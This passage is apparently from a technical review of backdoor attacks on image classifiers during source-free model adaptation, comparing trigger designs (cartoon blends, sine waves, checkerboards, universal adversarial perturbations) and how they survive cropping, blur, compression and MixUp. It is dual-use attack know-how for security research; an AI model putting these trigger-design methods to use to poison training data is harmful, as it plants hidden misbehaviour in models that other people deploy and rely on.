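The 2024 version of Sheng and colleagues' paper allows a rough test of the claim on model adaptation itself. Besides Hello Kitty, it reports results for SIG, the small BadNets patch and a blended picture of Jerry Mouse, another cartoon character. It reports each alternative on only one, favourable task. All the results are for SHOT with pseudo-label selection, so they can be compared with those for Hello Kitty on the same tasks.

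| Trigger | Source → target | ASR (%) | Hello Kitty on the same task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Art → Real World (OfficeHome) | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| BadNets | DSLR → Amazon (Office) | 35.2 | 72.4 |
| Jerry Mouse | Real World → Product (OfficeHome) | 25.1 | 41.3 |

The results suggest that a trigger's meaning does not decide how learnable it is. The wave trigger, SIG, had a success rate within a point of Hello Kitty's, while the other cartoon, Jerry Mouse, was 16 points below Hello Kitty. The BadNets patch had less than half of Hello Kitty's success rate, but it also covers only a small part of the image, so this result does not isolate the effect of meaning.

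The near-tie may make SIG look better than it is. If its one reported task was among its best, the gap was probably wider on others. One also cannot tell from three single results how much of any difference is due to chance. The SIG and Jerry Mouse figures come from different tasks, so one can compare each trigger's gap from Hello Kitty but not the two triggers directly. However, SIG may have achieved its result with a weaker signal. At the strength Barni and colleagues used in training, it changes a pixel by at most 20 levels, compared with up to 51 for the blend.

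Two cartoons can differ in contrast, area covered and fine detail, any of which could affect how strongly an encoder responds. A fairer test would compare Hello Kitty with the same picture cut into tiles and rearranged, which would keep the colours and the blend weight but remove the character. The main text of the 2025 version has no such control and leaves out the comparison with other hand-made triggers, although it reports much higher success rates for Hello Kitty.

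### Standing out from natural images

In a more recent attack, *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NRC, derive a trigger from the statistics of photographs, ignoring meaning. They use no surrogate model or images. They consider clean-label poisoning, in which the trigger is the only thing the attacker can make all the poisoned images share. They argue that a learnable trigger should be a change that stands out from the ways natural images already vary.

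How easily a model can learn a trigger depends on both the size of the change the trigger makes and how much images vary without it. Suppose a trigger shifts some measurement of the image by 10 units. The shift is hard to detect if that measurement typically varies by 50 units between photographs, but obvious if it typically varies by 5. The Fisher discriminant ratio expresses this as the squared difference between the clean and triggered averages, divided by the sum of the two variances. It is 10² / (50² + 50²) = 0.02 in the first case and 10² / (5² + 5²) = 2 in the second.

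For a whole image, the ratio in the most revealing direction is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. Measuring it would require a collection of images, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. They also restrict the trigger to changes in brightness, the same in all three colour channels. The task is then to find the pattern $g$ that maximises

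$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and neighbours are pixels next to each other horizontally or vertically. Every value lies between −1 and 1, so no squared difference can exceed 4 and no $g_i^2$ can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels, alternating between +1 and −1, reaches both limits everywhere. No other pattern can therefore score higher, and only the checkerboard with its colours swapped scores as high.

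A grid of four pixels makes this concrete. It has four pairs of neighbours, two horizontal and two vertical. The sums of squared differences for a checkerboard, two halves and a flat pattern are

$$\begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 \end{pmatrix} \to 16, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \to 8, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} +1 & +1 \\ +1 & +1 \end{pmatrix} \to 0$$

In the checkerboard, all four pairs differ by 2, and each contributes 4. In the two-halves pattern, only the horizontal pairs differ. The second term of the formula is the same for all three patterns, so it does not affect the ranking. By this measure, a cartoon with large areas of uniform colour would be a rather poor trigger.

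The checkerboard trigger is effective in ordinary labelled training. On CIFAR-10, altering 20 of the 50,000 training images by at most 10 levels out of 255 gave an ASR of 95.72%, averaged over five runs, without reducing clean accuracy. Altering a single image gave 74.41%. A network trained on clean data assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the networks trained on poisoned data learned the response from the altered images. A universal perturbation differs in that it already changes the predictions of a clean model.

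SIG reached only 0.36% with the same number of images and the same maximum change, which shows that the shape of a pattern can matter a lot when the attacker has few images. This result does not mean that SIG is unlearnable, because Barni and colleagues altered a fifth or more of the target class and used a stronger signal.

### Is standing out enough?

Yang and colleagues separate the question of which pattern stands out most from whether a network will learn it. They tested learnability by training on several patterns under identical conditions. The score in the table is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels in a 32 × 32 image, calculated for this report as a percentage of the checkerboard's. Salt-and-pepper noise sets each pixel to +1 or −1 at random, so its score is an expected value.

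| Pattern | Score (% of checkerboard) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel checkerboard | 100 | 95.72 |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 50 | 84.01 |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 50 | 58.44 |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 48 | 33.93 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50 | 4.15 |

The pattern with the highest score also has the highest ASR, but the other four have almost identical scores and their ASRs range from 4% to 84%, so contrast between neighbours explains only part of the result. Regularity probably matters too. Stripes and checkerboards repeat the same small arrangement across the whole image, so a single small filter can detect them anywhere. Random noise has no repeated arrangement, so the network would have to memorise much more of the pattern to recognise it.

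Yang and colleagues found similar evidence with a pattern computed from the measured statistics of CIFAR-10. Its ASR was only 10.23% when it could use colour freely, but rose to 93.48% when they restricted it to brightness. The restricted pattern resembled an irregular checkerboard. A restriction cannot increase the best possible separation from natural images, so by their measure the colour pattern should have stood out at least as much, yet the network made little use of it.

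The tests closest to model adaptation use networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues tuned all the layers of three such networks on 100 of those classes. They altered 520 images, or 40% of the target class, by at most 16 levels. The ASR was highest on ConvNeXt-S, at about 85%, while ResNet-50 reached about 82% and Swin-T about 79%. Sheng and colleagues use ResNet-50 in most of their experiments. These results show that a pretrained network can learn a trigger that has no meaning to a person, even when it has seen the target class before.

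However, these networks were tuned with the correct label for every image. Switching from 1,000 classes to 100 also normally requires a new final layer, so they may have started with less confident predictions of the target class than a source model does in adaptation. With SHOT or NRC, the model would have to learn the trigger from its own predictions, and these experiments do not test that.

The checkerboard is also vulnerable to blurring, because it changes sign at every pixel and averaging neighbouring pixels cancels it. A moderate blur reduced the attack success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to about 10–13% on the larger ImageNet photographs. The coarser 2 × 2 blocks resist blurring better but are much harder for a network to learn from the same number of images.

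## How is a universal perturbation turned into a trigger?

An attacker needs a neural network to compute a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), but not to draw a cartoon, wave or checkerboard. The attacker takes a trained network, searches for a pattern that changes its predictions, and uses that pattern as a trigger, hoping the victim's network will also respond to it.

### One pattern for most images

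Early methods fitted a separate adversarial perturbation to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint pattern can change a network's prediction on most photographs. They call a pattern $v$ universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

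Here $\hat k(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to image $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images. The first condition limits the strength of the pattern to $\xi$. Backdoor research mostly uses the L-infinity bound, which limits the change to each pixel value. With a bound of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of 200 can end up anywhere from 190 to 210.

The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the pattern is added. With $\delta = 0.2$, the minimum is 80%. The new class can be any other class, so a high fooling rate does not imply a high ASR, which counts only images assigned to the target class.

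### Building the pattern image by image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a blank pattern and work through a set of images, adding the current pattern to each one and checking whether it changes the network's prediction. If it doesn't, they find the smallest extra change that pushes the image across a class boundary and add that change to the pattern. They then bring the pattern back within its size limit, which for an L-infinity limit means clipping each of the pattern's pixel values.

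Suppose an image has only two pixels, the bound is 10 and the current pattern is (6, −4). If the next image needs a change of (7, 1), the sum is (13, −3), which is clipped to (10, −3). The clipped pattern may no longer fool the model on that image or on earlier ones, so the algorithm makes several passes over the images until the fooling rate is high enough.

For each of six networks, a pattern computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a bound of 10 fooled the network on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 other photographs. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs fooled GoogLeNet, one of the six, on more than 30% of new images, although most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had at most one photograph among the 500.

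On another network, CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of predictions, while a random pattern of the same overall strength changed about 10%. The proposed explanation is that the smallest changes needed to fool the network on different photographs have many directions in common. A random mixture of 100 of these directions changed nearly 38% of predictions on new images.

This algorithm doesn't let the attacker choose the new class. Most of the fooled images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, which may not include the one a backdoor attacker wants.

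### Training a generator to reach a chosen class

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, present a method, known as GAP, that can aim for a particular class. They feed a fixed random pattern into a second neural network, the generator, which turns it into a perturbation. They scale the output to respect the bound, add it to a batch of photographs and pass these through the classifier under attack. The classifier stays fixed, and training adjusts the generator until its output has the desired effect. For a target class $t$, the loss on each image is

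$$\ell = \log\bigl(-\log p_t(x+v)\bigr)$$

where $p_t(x+v)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target class. The inner part, $-\log p_t$, is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so making the loss small pushes the image towards the target class. The true class of the photograph does not appear in the formula. The same pattern has to work on dogs, teapots and everything else, so it cannot depend much on what any one photograph contains.

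With a bound of 10, the method made the Inception-v3 network classify an average of 52.0% of ImageNet photographs as the chosen class, across ten randomly selected targets. The rate was 74.1% for "soccer ball" and 61.8% for "finch". Poursaeed and colleagues observed that the perturbations contained patterns resembling the target class.

### From surrogate to poisoned images

Sheng and colleagues use GAP to make their perturbation trigger. GAP requires access to the classifier's internals, which the attacker does not have for the victim's source model. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate on the target-domain images and uses GAP to compute a perturbation that pushes the surrogate's predictions towards the target class. The attacker then adds this perturbation to the images selected for poisoning.

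The attacker trains the surrogate differently in the two versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, the attacker submits the target images to the source model and trains the surrogate on its predictions. Many of these predictions are wrong, and on the OfficeHome task from artistic images to clip art, the source model labeled only 43.6% of images correctly. Wrong labels don't necessarily make the surrogate worse, because it should imitate the victim, including its mistakes.

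The 2025 version trained the surrogate on the true labels of the target images instead. The attacker then doesn't have to query the source model but must have the labels. A surrogate trained this way may resemble the victim's adapted model more than the source model, which could help because the backdoor only has to work on the adapted model. However, the two versions also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much the new surrogate contributed to the higher success rates in 2025.

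The 2025 version is also somewhat unclear about the trigger's size. In the main description, the perturbation is as large as the image, but the implementation details list a patch of 120 or 100 pixels. Networks of this kind usually take images 224 pixels wide, so the patch would cover only part of each image.

### Why such a pattern should be easy to learn

The evidence that a pretrained model will readily respond to the trigger is stronger for the perturbation than for the cartoon. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examined how a network responds to a universal perturbation on its own and when added to a photograph.

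They recorded the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, for a photograph alone, for a perturbation alone and for the two added together. An ImageNet network produces 1,000 logits for each input. They then calculated whether the photograph's logits or the perturbation's correlated better with those of the combination. They first tested this measure on 1,000 pairs of overlaid photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combination the same class as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that was the photograph with the higher correlation.

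For a perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the combined logits followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. When random noise was added instead, the combined logits still followed those of the photograph, with a correlation of 0.91 at moderate noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that the photograph acts like noise added to it.

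If that is right, it should hardly matter which photographs the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. They tested this by replacing ImageNet with three other photograph collections, and performance dropped only marginally. Perturbations computed from the scenes in Places365, for example, still made ResNet-152 assign an average of 62.5% of ImageNet photographs to the chosen class. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has some effect. They also adjusted the perturbation's pixels directly, without a generator, and reached 53.4% on Inception-v3, about the same as GAP.

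By contrast, perturbations fitted to a single image, when taken on their own, produced logits that had little to do with the final prediction. They seemed to form the features of the wrong class only in combination with their image. This suggests that a universal perturbation is preferable as a trigger, because a trigger must produce a similar response across the many poisoned images a model learns from.

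### A head start, and its cost

In the earlier toy example, tuning taught the encoder to add $b \times s$ to an image's first number, its resemblance to the target class, where $s$ is the strength of the trigger feature. Suppose a perturbation with class features already adds an amount $u$ to that number before any tuning. The frozen classifier assigns a triggered image of the other class to the target class when

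$$u + b\,s > 1$$

With $s = 1$, $b$ has to exceed 1 if there are no class features, but only 0.4 if $u = 0.6$. The perturbation is too weak to fool the original model, but it reduces the change that tuning has to make.

However, $u$ also makes the poisoned images of the target class easier to classify, and the push towards the trigger is proportional to $s(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the target class. If the scores of a typical target-class image are 1 and 0, the standard conversion gives $p = 0.73$. Adding 0.6 to the first score raises $p$ to 0.83, which weakens the push by about 38%. The perturbation still helps, because the distance left to cover is 60% shorter. For a more confident model, with scores five times as large, the push would be about 95% weaker, and the class features would slow learning down.

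A perturbation that closely resembles the target class should help most on target-class images that the source model misclassifies, because it can move them towards the pseudo-label the attacker needs. On images that the model already classifies with confidence, a prominent pattern unrelated to the class might work better. The checkerboard is one such pattern, and it needs no surrogate.

### Moving from one network to another

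Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred fairly well, with fooling rates between 39% and 74% on networks other than the one used to compute them. But these perturbations did not have to produce a particular class.

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of transfer for the "sea lion" perturbation. The table shows some of their results in per cent. VGG-16 and VGG-19 belong to the same family, while GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have different designs.

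| Computed on | Tested on | Misclassified | Classified as sea lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 92.5 | 75.6 |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4 | 44.5 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 80.5 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1 | 1.6 |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 34.9 | 0.3 |

The perturbation often caused errors in networks of other families, but it made them predict "sea lion" at most 1.63% of the time for any pair of networks from different families. Transfer was uneven even between the two VGG networks. These figures come from a single target class, and under the definition used, the misclassified images may include some that the network gets wrong even without the perturbation.

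One explanation is that networks with different designs recognise a class by partly different details. GAP and similar methods search for whatever most raises the class's score in one network, which may include details that no other network associates with the class. Causing an error without targeting a particular class is much easier, because any of the other 999 classes will do.

An attacker can compute a perturbation on several networks at once to make it less specific to any of them. Poursaeed and colleagues tried this for untargeted perturbations. Patterns computed on VGG-16 or VGG-19 alone had fooling rates of 52.2% and 49.0% on ResNet-152, and a pattern computed on both reached 54.1%. The gain is small, perhaps because the two training networks are similar. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) also trains a generator specifically to improve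 transfer.

Poor transfer to the target class may matter less for a backdoor, because the victim's network can learn to associate the pattern with that class during adaptation. At the start, the network only has to respond strongly to the pattern. In the toy example, such a perturbation has a large $s$ and a $u$ near zero. The many errors in networks of other families suggest that they do respond to the pattern, although these experiments did not measure how easily they could learn it. The networks tested had also all learned from ImageNet, whereas in adaptation the surrogate and the source model have also learned from different visual domains, which probably makes transfer harder.

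### Fooling a clean model and activating a backdoor

A perturbation trigger can therefore succeed in two ways. It may push even a model adapted without poisoned images towards the target class, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, or it may activate an association that the model learned from poisoned images. Only the second is a backdoor, so removing the poisoned images would prevent it but would not stop a perturbation that also fools clean models.

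Testing the same perturbation on two models, one adapted on clean images and the other on poisoned images, would separate the two effects. If the clean model assigned 20% of the triggered images to the target class and the poisoned model assigned 75%, poisoning would account for 55 percentage points. The *Checkerboard* experiments included a control of this kind.

Sheng and colleagues do not report this comparison, since their tables give the accuracy of unadapted and cleanly adapted models but not their ASR. They expect the perturbation to be less successful on the source model than on the surrogate. They attribute this to data augmentation in the 2024 version and to weak transfer between architectures in the 2025 version.

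The 2024 results are nevertheless some indirect evidence that fooling plays a small part. With SHOT and true-label selection, the perturbation reached an ASR of only 2.1% on the OfficeHome task from artistic images to real-world photographs, and 2.8% in the reverse direction. These rates were measured after poisoned adaptation, so the perturbation alone can hardly have had much effect on these models.

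On the task from artistic images to clip art, the ASR was 37.7%, but it dropped to 1.4% when the user applied a defence during adaptation. If the perturbation could fool the model without poisoning, more of its effect would probably have remained, unless the defence also made the model less sensitive to perturbations in general. The gradual rise in ASR during tuning, described earlier for one task, also suggests that the model learned the trigger, but it is less conclusive because clean tuning might change a model's sensitivity too.

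*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) distinguishes between implanting a backdoor during training and activating it afterwards. It generates a different trigger for each image, meant to help in both phases. A trigger can do well in one phase and badly in the other. For instance, a model may learn a faint pattern that is still too weak to override the content of a test image.

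### An optimised trigger for video

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) had already used universal perturbations as triggers in labelled training, because the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues did badly outside small, simple datasets. With 30% of the target class poisoned, that attack had an ASR of 78.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with fewer images each, and 25.2% on ten classes of larger photographs. On UCF-101, a collection of videos of 101 human actions, its ASR was 1.1%. OfficeHome also has many classes and fairly large images, so a fixed pattern's success on CIFAR-10 may not predict how well it works in adaptation.

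Zhao and colleagues computed a small square patch for the corner of the video. Like GAP, their method starts from a trained classifier and searches for a pattern that makes it assign inputs from all other classes to the target class. The patch covers about 1% of each frame and its pixels can take any value, whereas GAP makes small changes throughout the image. Before adding the patch, they distorted the poisoned videos slightly, as Turner and colleagues had done with images.

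The table gives their ASR in per cent on UCF-101, again with 30% of the target class poisoned, which is 0.3% of all the training videos.

| Trigger | No distortion | Distorted towards another class | Distorted towards equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random pattern, different in each frame | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Universal perturbation | 61.1 | 82.2 | 76.9 |

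Distortion raised the universal patch's success rate by 16 to 21 points but did not improve the other triggers. On another video collection, HMDB-51, the patch succeeded 69.2% of the time without distortion and about 81% with it. These results are much clearer than any of the comparisons between hand-made triggers. But the attacker in this study knew the victim's architecture and had the training data, so the surrogate network used to compute the patch was close to the victim's. Sheng and colleagues' attacker also has the images used for tuning but cannot inspect the source model, so the surrogate may differ more from the victim's network.

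The ASR stayed above 60% when Zhao and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, but fell to nearly zero when they poisoned all of it. They suspect that, without clean examples, the network never learned the normal features of the class, which the patch was designed to imitate, and relied on more prominent ones instead. The distortion may have been one of these, since it was in every target-class training video but not in the test videos. Sheng and colleagues also poison the whole target class, but their attack succeeds. This could be because a source model has already learned the class from clean images, or because their method adds no distortion.

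The near-zero result also suggests that the patch couldn't fool just any network of the right architecture. If it could, it should have kept some of its effect when the poisoning failed.

A trigger computed for one kind of input can be much less effective on another. Some video systems use optical flow, a record of how things move between frames, in addition to colour images. Zhao and colleagues computed the patch on colour images, added it to the videos and then derived the optical flow from the patched videos. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was 68.5% for the network that used colour and 15.2% for the one that used optical flow. A system that averaged the two networks was still vulnerable, with an ASR of 54.7%.

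## Which triggers survive data augmentation?

Data augmentation randomly alters the poisoned pictures each time the network trains on them, so the network can only learn from what remains of the trigger, whether the attacker drew it or computed it. Crops and flips are routine, self-supervised methods usually add colour changes, and some add blur. A trigger can fail during training because too little of it is left to learn from, or at test time because it no longer resembles what the network learned.

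### What a random crop leaves

A common pipeline scales every picture to 256 × 256 pixels and trains on a random 224 × 224 piece of it. The piece can start at any of 33 columns and any of 33 rows, which gives 1,089 possible crops. Suppose the trigger is a patch 20 pixels wide in the bottom right corner. Only the one crop that reaches fully into that corner contains the whole patch. A crop contains at least some of it if it starts at one of the last 20 columns and one of the last 20 rows:

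$$\Pr[\text{whole patch}] = \left(\tfrac{1}{33}\right)^2 \approx 0.1\%, \qquad \Pr[\text{at least part}] = \left(\tfrac{20}{33}\right)^2 \approx 37\%$$

Nearly two thirds of the crops contain no trigger. If a trigger covers the whole picture, the crop always keeps 224²/256² = 76.6% of its area but shifts it by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.

However, a corner is the worst place for a patch. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other positions.

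| Trigger | Crops with a whole patch | Crops with at least part | Average share of area kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-pixel patch in one corner | 0.1% | 37% | 10% |
| The same patch in all four corners | 0.4% | 100% | 10% |
| One patch at a random position | 75% | 95% | 86% |
| One patch near the centre | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full-image pattern | – | 100% | 77% |

Every crop includes the middle 192 × 192 pixels, so a patch there always survives. Turner and colleagues put a patch in each of the four corners, so every crop keeps some of the trigger, but it may be very little. The central crop, which many pipelines use for testing, keeps only a 4 × 4 piece of each 20 × 20 patch.

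Self-supervised training usually crops away more of the image and then enlarges what remains. A random crop 128 pixels wide keeps a quarter of a full-image trigger's area. Of these crops, 71% contain all of a 20-pixel patch in the centre, but about 98% contain no part of one in a corner.

Shifting a full-image trigger probably does little to weaken it if the pattern repeats. The bands of SIG, the sine-wave trigger, activate the same filters wherever they fall. Shifting the single-pixel checkerboard by one pixel swaps its bright and dark squares, and about half of all crops contain this reversed version. Yang and colleagues added the checkerboard before the usual spatial augmentation and their attack still worked, so the network evidently responded to both versions.

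A universal perturbation need not have such regularity. As Poursaeed and colleagues describe it, GAP fits the pattern to a network at one fixed alignment, and its loss does not favour patterns that still work after a shift. The perturbation may still tolerate shifts, because the surrogate network was usually trained on cropped images.

### Flipping and resizing

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured how closely a test trigger has to match the one in the training images. They added a 3 × 3 square to the corner of a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images, and trained two networks on the result. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%.

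They then transformed whole test images. One transformation flipped the image left to right, and the other shrank it by a few pixels and added a black border at random around it. The table shows the ASR in per cent for VGG-19, one of the networks. In the "randomised" attacks, they also applied such transformations to the poisoned images before training.

| Attack | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
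|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Faint square | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Opaque square, randomised | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Faint square, randomised | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Symmetrical trigger, randomised | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Flipping the image had no effect on the symmetrical trigger, which looks the same when flipped. Li and colleagues call the faint square a blended attack, but it is the same small square at a weight of 0.2, so these results do not cover a trigger blended across the whole image, such as Hello Kitty.

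The ordinary attacks were so fragile partly because of how Li and colleagues built them. They cropped the clean images first and added the trigger afterwards, so the network only ever saw it in one place. For the randomised attacks, the training loss on the poisoned images becomes an average over transformations:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\bigl(C(T_\theta(x); w),\, t\bigr)\right]$$

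Here $C$ is the network with weights $w$, $x$ is a poisoned image, $t$ is the target class and $T_\theta$ is a transformation with random settings $\theta$. In practice, they drew one random transformation for each poisoned image. When they tested the randomised attacks, they also transformed the clean training images so that the black border could not itself become a trigger.

In model adaptation, the attacker adds the trigger before the user's pipeline runs, so the user's own crops and flips vary how the trigger appears during training. Augmentation removes a small corner patch from most training images, but it can also help the attacker, because if the network still learns a trigger despite augmentation, the backdoor should also tolerate shifts and flips at test time. The sharp drop after a two-pixel shift is therefore a poor guide to how triggers perform in model adaptation.

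Randomising the trigger lowered the clean-label attack's ASR on unchanged test images from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that this attack had too few poisoned images for a trigger that varies. The same could happen in adaptation, where the target class may have only a few dozen images.

They also report that these test-time transformations are even more effective when the trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. This result fits the concern that such a pattern depends on its alignment with the image, but it does not show how well a perturbation would work if the network had been trained throughout on cropped and flipped copies of it.

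Resizing can also erase fine patterns, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If an image shrinks to half its width by averaging 2 × 2 blocks, each block of a single-pixel checkerboard contains two bright and two dark pixels, so all the blocks average to the same value and the pattern vanishes. A cartoon with large areas of uniform colour looks much the same at the smaller size.

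### Colour changes and blur

A change in brightness adds about the same amount to every pixel, so it leaves a trigger intact except where pixels reach pure black or white. Reducing the contrast weakens the trigger proportionally, so at 60% contrast a perturbation of 10 levels becomes one of 6. Li and colleagues found that darkening the grey part of their square at test time sharply lowered the ASR, while brightening it had no effect.

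Converting a picture to greyscale can remove a trigger made mostly of colour. The usual conversion sums 29.9% of the red value, 58.7% of the green and 11.4% of the blue, so a pattern that adds 10 levels of red and subtracts 5.1 of green almost cancels out. The checkerboard makes the same change in all three channels, so the conversion doesn't affect it, and a cartoon usually keeps its outlines. A perturbation computed with GAP can vary freely in each channel, so some of it may be lost.

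Blur mainly affects fine detail. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the single-pixel checkerboard and a coarser version made of 2 × 2 blocks. They blurred with a 3 × 3 grid of weights, which become more even as σ increases. These weights determine how strong each pattern remains away from the image edges.

| σ | Single-pixel pattern: strength left | ASR (%) | 2 × 2 blocks: strength left | ASR (%) |
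|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 95.97 | 62% | 43.50 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.67 | 20% | 70.84 |
| 2.0 | 8% | 0.85 | 13% | 51.31 |

Under the mildest blur, the coarse pattern did worse than the fine one, even though it was added to 100 training images and the fine one to only 20. A network can evidently learn the fine pattern very well when a third of its original strength remains, but not when only a few per cent does. Remaining strength does not fully explain these results, since the coarse trigger did better at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.5. Perhaps the stronger blur also removed detail in the photographs that had competed with the trigger.

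JPEG compression discards fine detail too. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel checkerboard had an ASR below 1% at quality settings of 50, 75 and 85, and 44.77% at 95. The coarse version had an ASR of 23.87% at 75 and 47.54% at 85. Recompressing a dataset before training could therefore remove a fine trigger.

Blurring weakens the same pattern more on a smaller image, where its details span fewer pixels. On traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, averaging three neighbouring pixels leaves 59% of SIG's strength. With the same six cycles on an image 224 pixels wide, the wave repeats about every 37 pixels and keeps 99%. Hello Kitty should also withstand a blur of this size. A universal perturbation may contain both coarse shapes and fine texture, and only a test on the actual pattern would show how much of its effect depends on the texture.

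### Choosing frequencies that survive

Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) chose the trigger in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* partly because it resists filtering. They use the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves with different spacings and gives the intensity of each. High frequencies correspond to edges and fine texture, and low frequencies to smooth areas.

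They first filter the images, for example with a blur, to find frequencies whose intensities change little. Among these, they prefer frequencies whose intensities differ a lot from image to image. They then set the intensity of each chosen frequency to the same target value in every image, slightly above its average. If one picture has an intensity of 5 at that frequency and another has 20, a target of 25 adds 20 to the first and 5 to the second, so the visible change differs between the pictures. A limit on the size of the change keeps it hard to see.

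Yue and colleagues also note that higher frequencies and greater intensities make a trigger easier for a network to learn but also easier for people to notice. The checkerboard results support the claim about learning. They also point to a second drawback, since blurring or compressing an image removes high frequencies first.

The method reached an ASR above 90% on every task, including those using the self-supervised methods SimCLR and MoCo v2, the second of which uses blur in its augmentation. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell by about 2%. These results are encouraging for choosing frequencies, but cropping also changes the frequencies. Enlarging a half-width crop to full size doubles the spacing of every wave. The selection step checks for filtering but not cropping, so the high ASR suggests that the networks could tolerate such changes. However, these networks learned from scratch, unlike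 an adapted model.

### Erasing part of an image, or mixing two

Cutout erases a random square from each picture. It tends to erase patches in the centre and spare those in the corners, roughly the opposite of cropping. If the square covers a quarter of a 224-pixel image and lies entirely within the image, it touches a 20-pixel corner patch only about 3% of the time but completely erases one in the centre about 68% of the time. A full-image trigger always loses a quarter of its area. Repeating a small pattern across the picture protects it against both cropping and cutout, since neither can remove every copy without removing most of the picture.

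MixUp combines two whole pictures:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\omega)\,x_i + \omega\,x_j$$

Mixing two pictures with $\omega = 0.3$ reduces a perturbation of 10 levels to 7 if it is in the first picture and to 3 if it is in the second. Covering more of the image does not help, because mixing weakens every part of the trigger equally. Mixing also puts faint copies of the trigger on pictures from other classes, which weakens its association with the target class.

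Sheng and colleagues tested MixUp with NRC in their 2024 experiments. The starting figures match those for the perturbation trigger with pseudo-label selection. The experiments also used a reduced 40-class version of DomainNet, a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | ASR without MixUp (%) | ASR with MixUp (%) | Clean accuracy without (%) | Clean accuracy with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 45.3 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 80.1 |
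| OfficeHome | 22.3 | 11.3 | 69.7 | 61.7 |
| DomainNet | 23.6 | 9.4 | 80.9 | 78.3 |

MixUp cut the perturbation's ASR by about a third on Office, half on OfficeHome and three fifths on DomainNet, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points on Office and 8.0 on OfficeHome. The loss on OfficeHome cancels most of the gain from adaptation there. Sheng and colleagues attribute the loss to mixing in the objects themselves, and their own defence, MixAdapt, mixes mainly the backgrounds. They do not report the same test for the Hello Kitty trigger, so it is unclear whether it would survive MixUp better than the perturbation.

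### Do full-image triggers last longer?

Sheng and colleagues chose full-image triggers in 2024 because they expected augmentation to weaken or eliminate local triggers and to leave more of a global one. The crop arithmetic supports this for a patch in the corner but not for one near the centre. They report no experiment that changes only the trigger's size. Their closest comparison is the Office task on which BadNets had less than half of Hello Kitty's ASR, but those two triggers also differ in pattern and strength. Their version of BadNets replaces all four corners with fixed noise, and it may have worked at all because some of that noise should remain after an ordinary crop.

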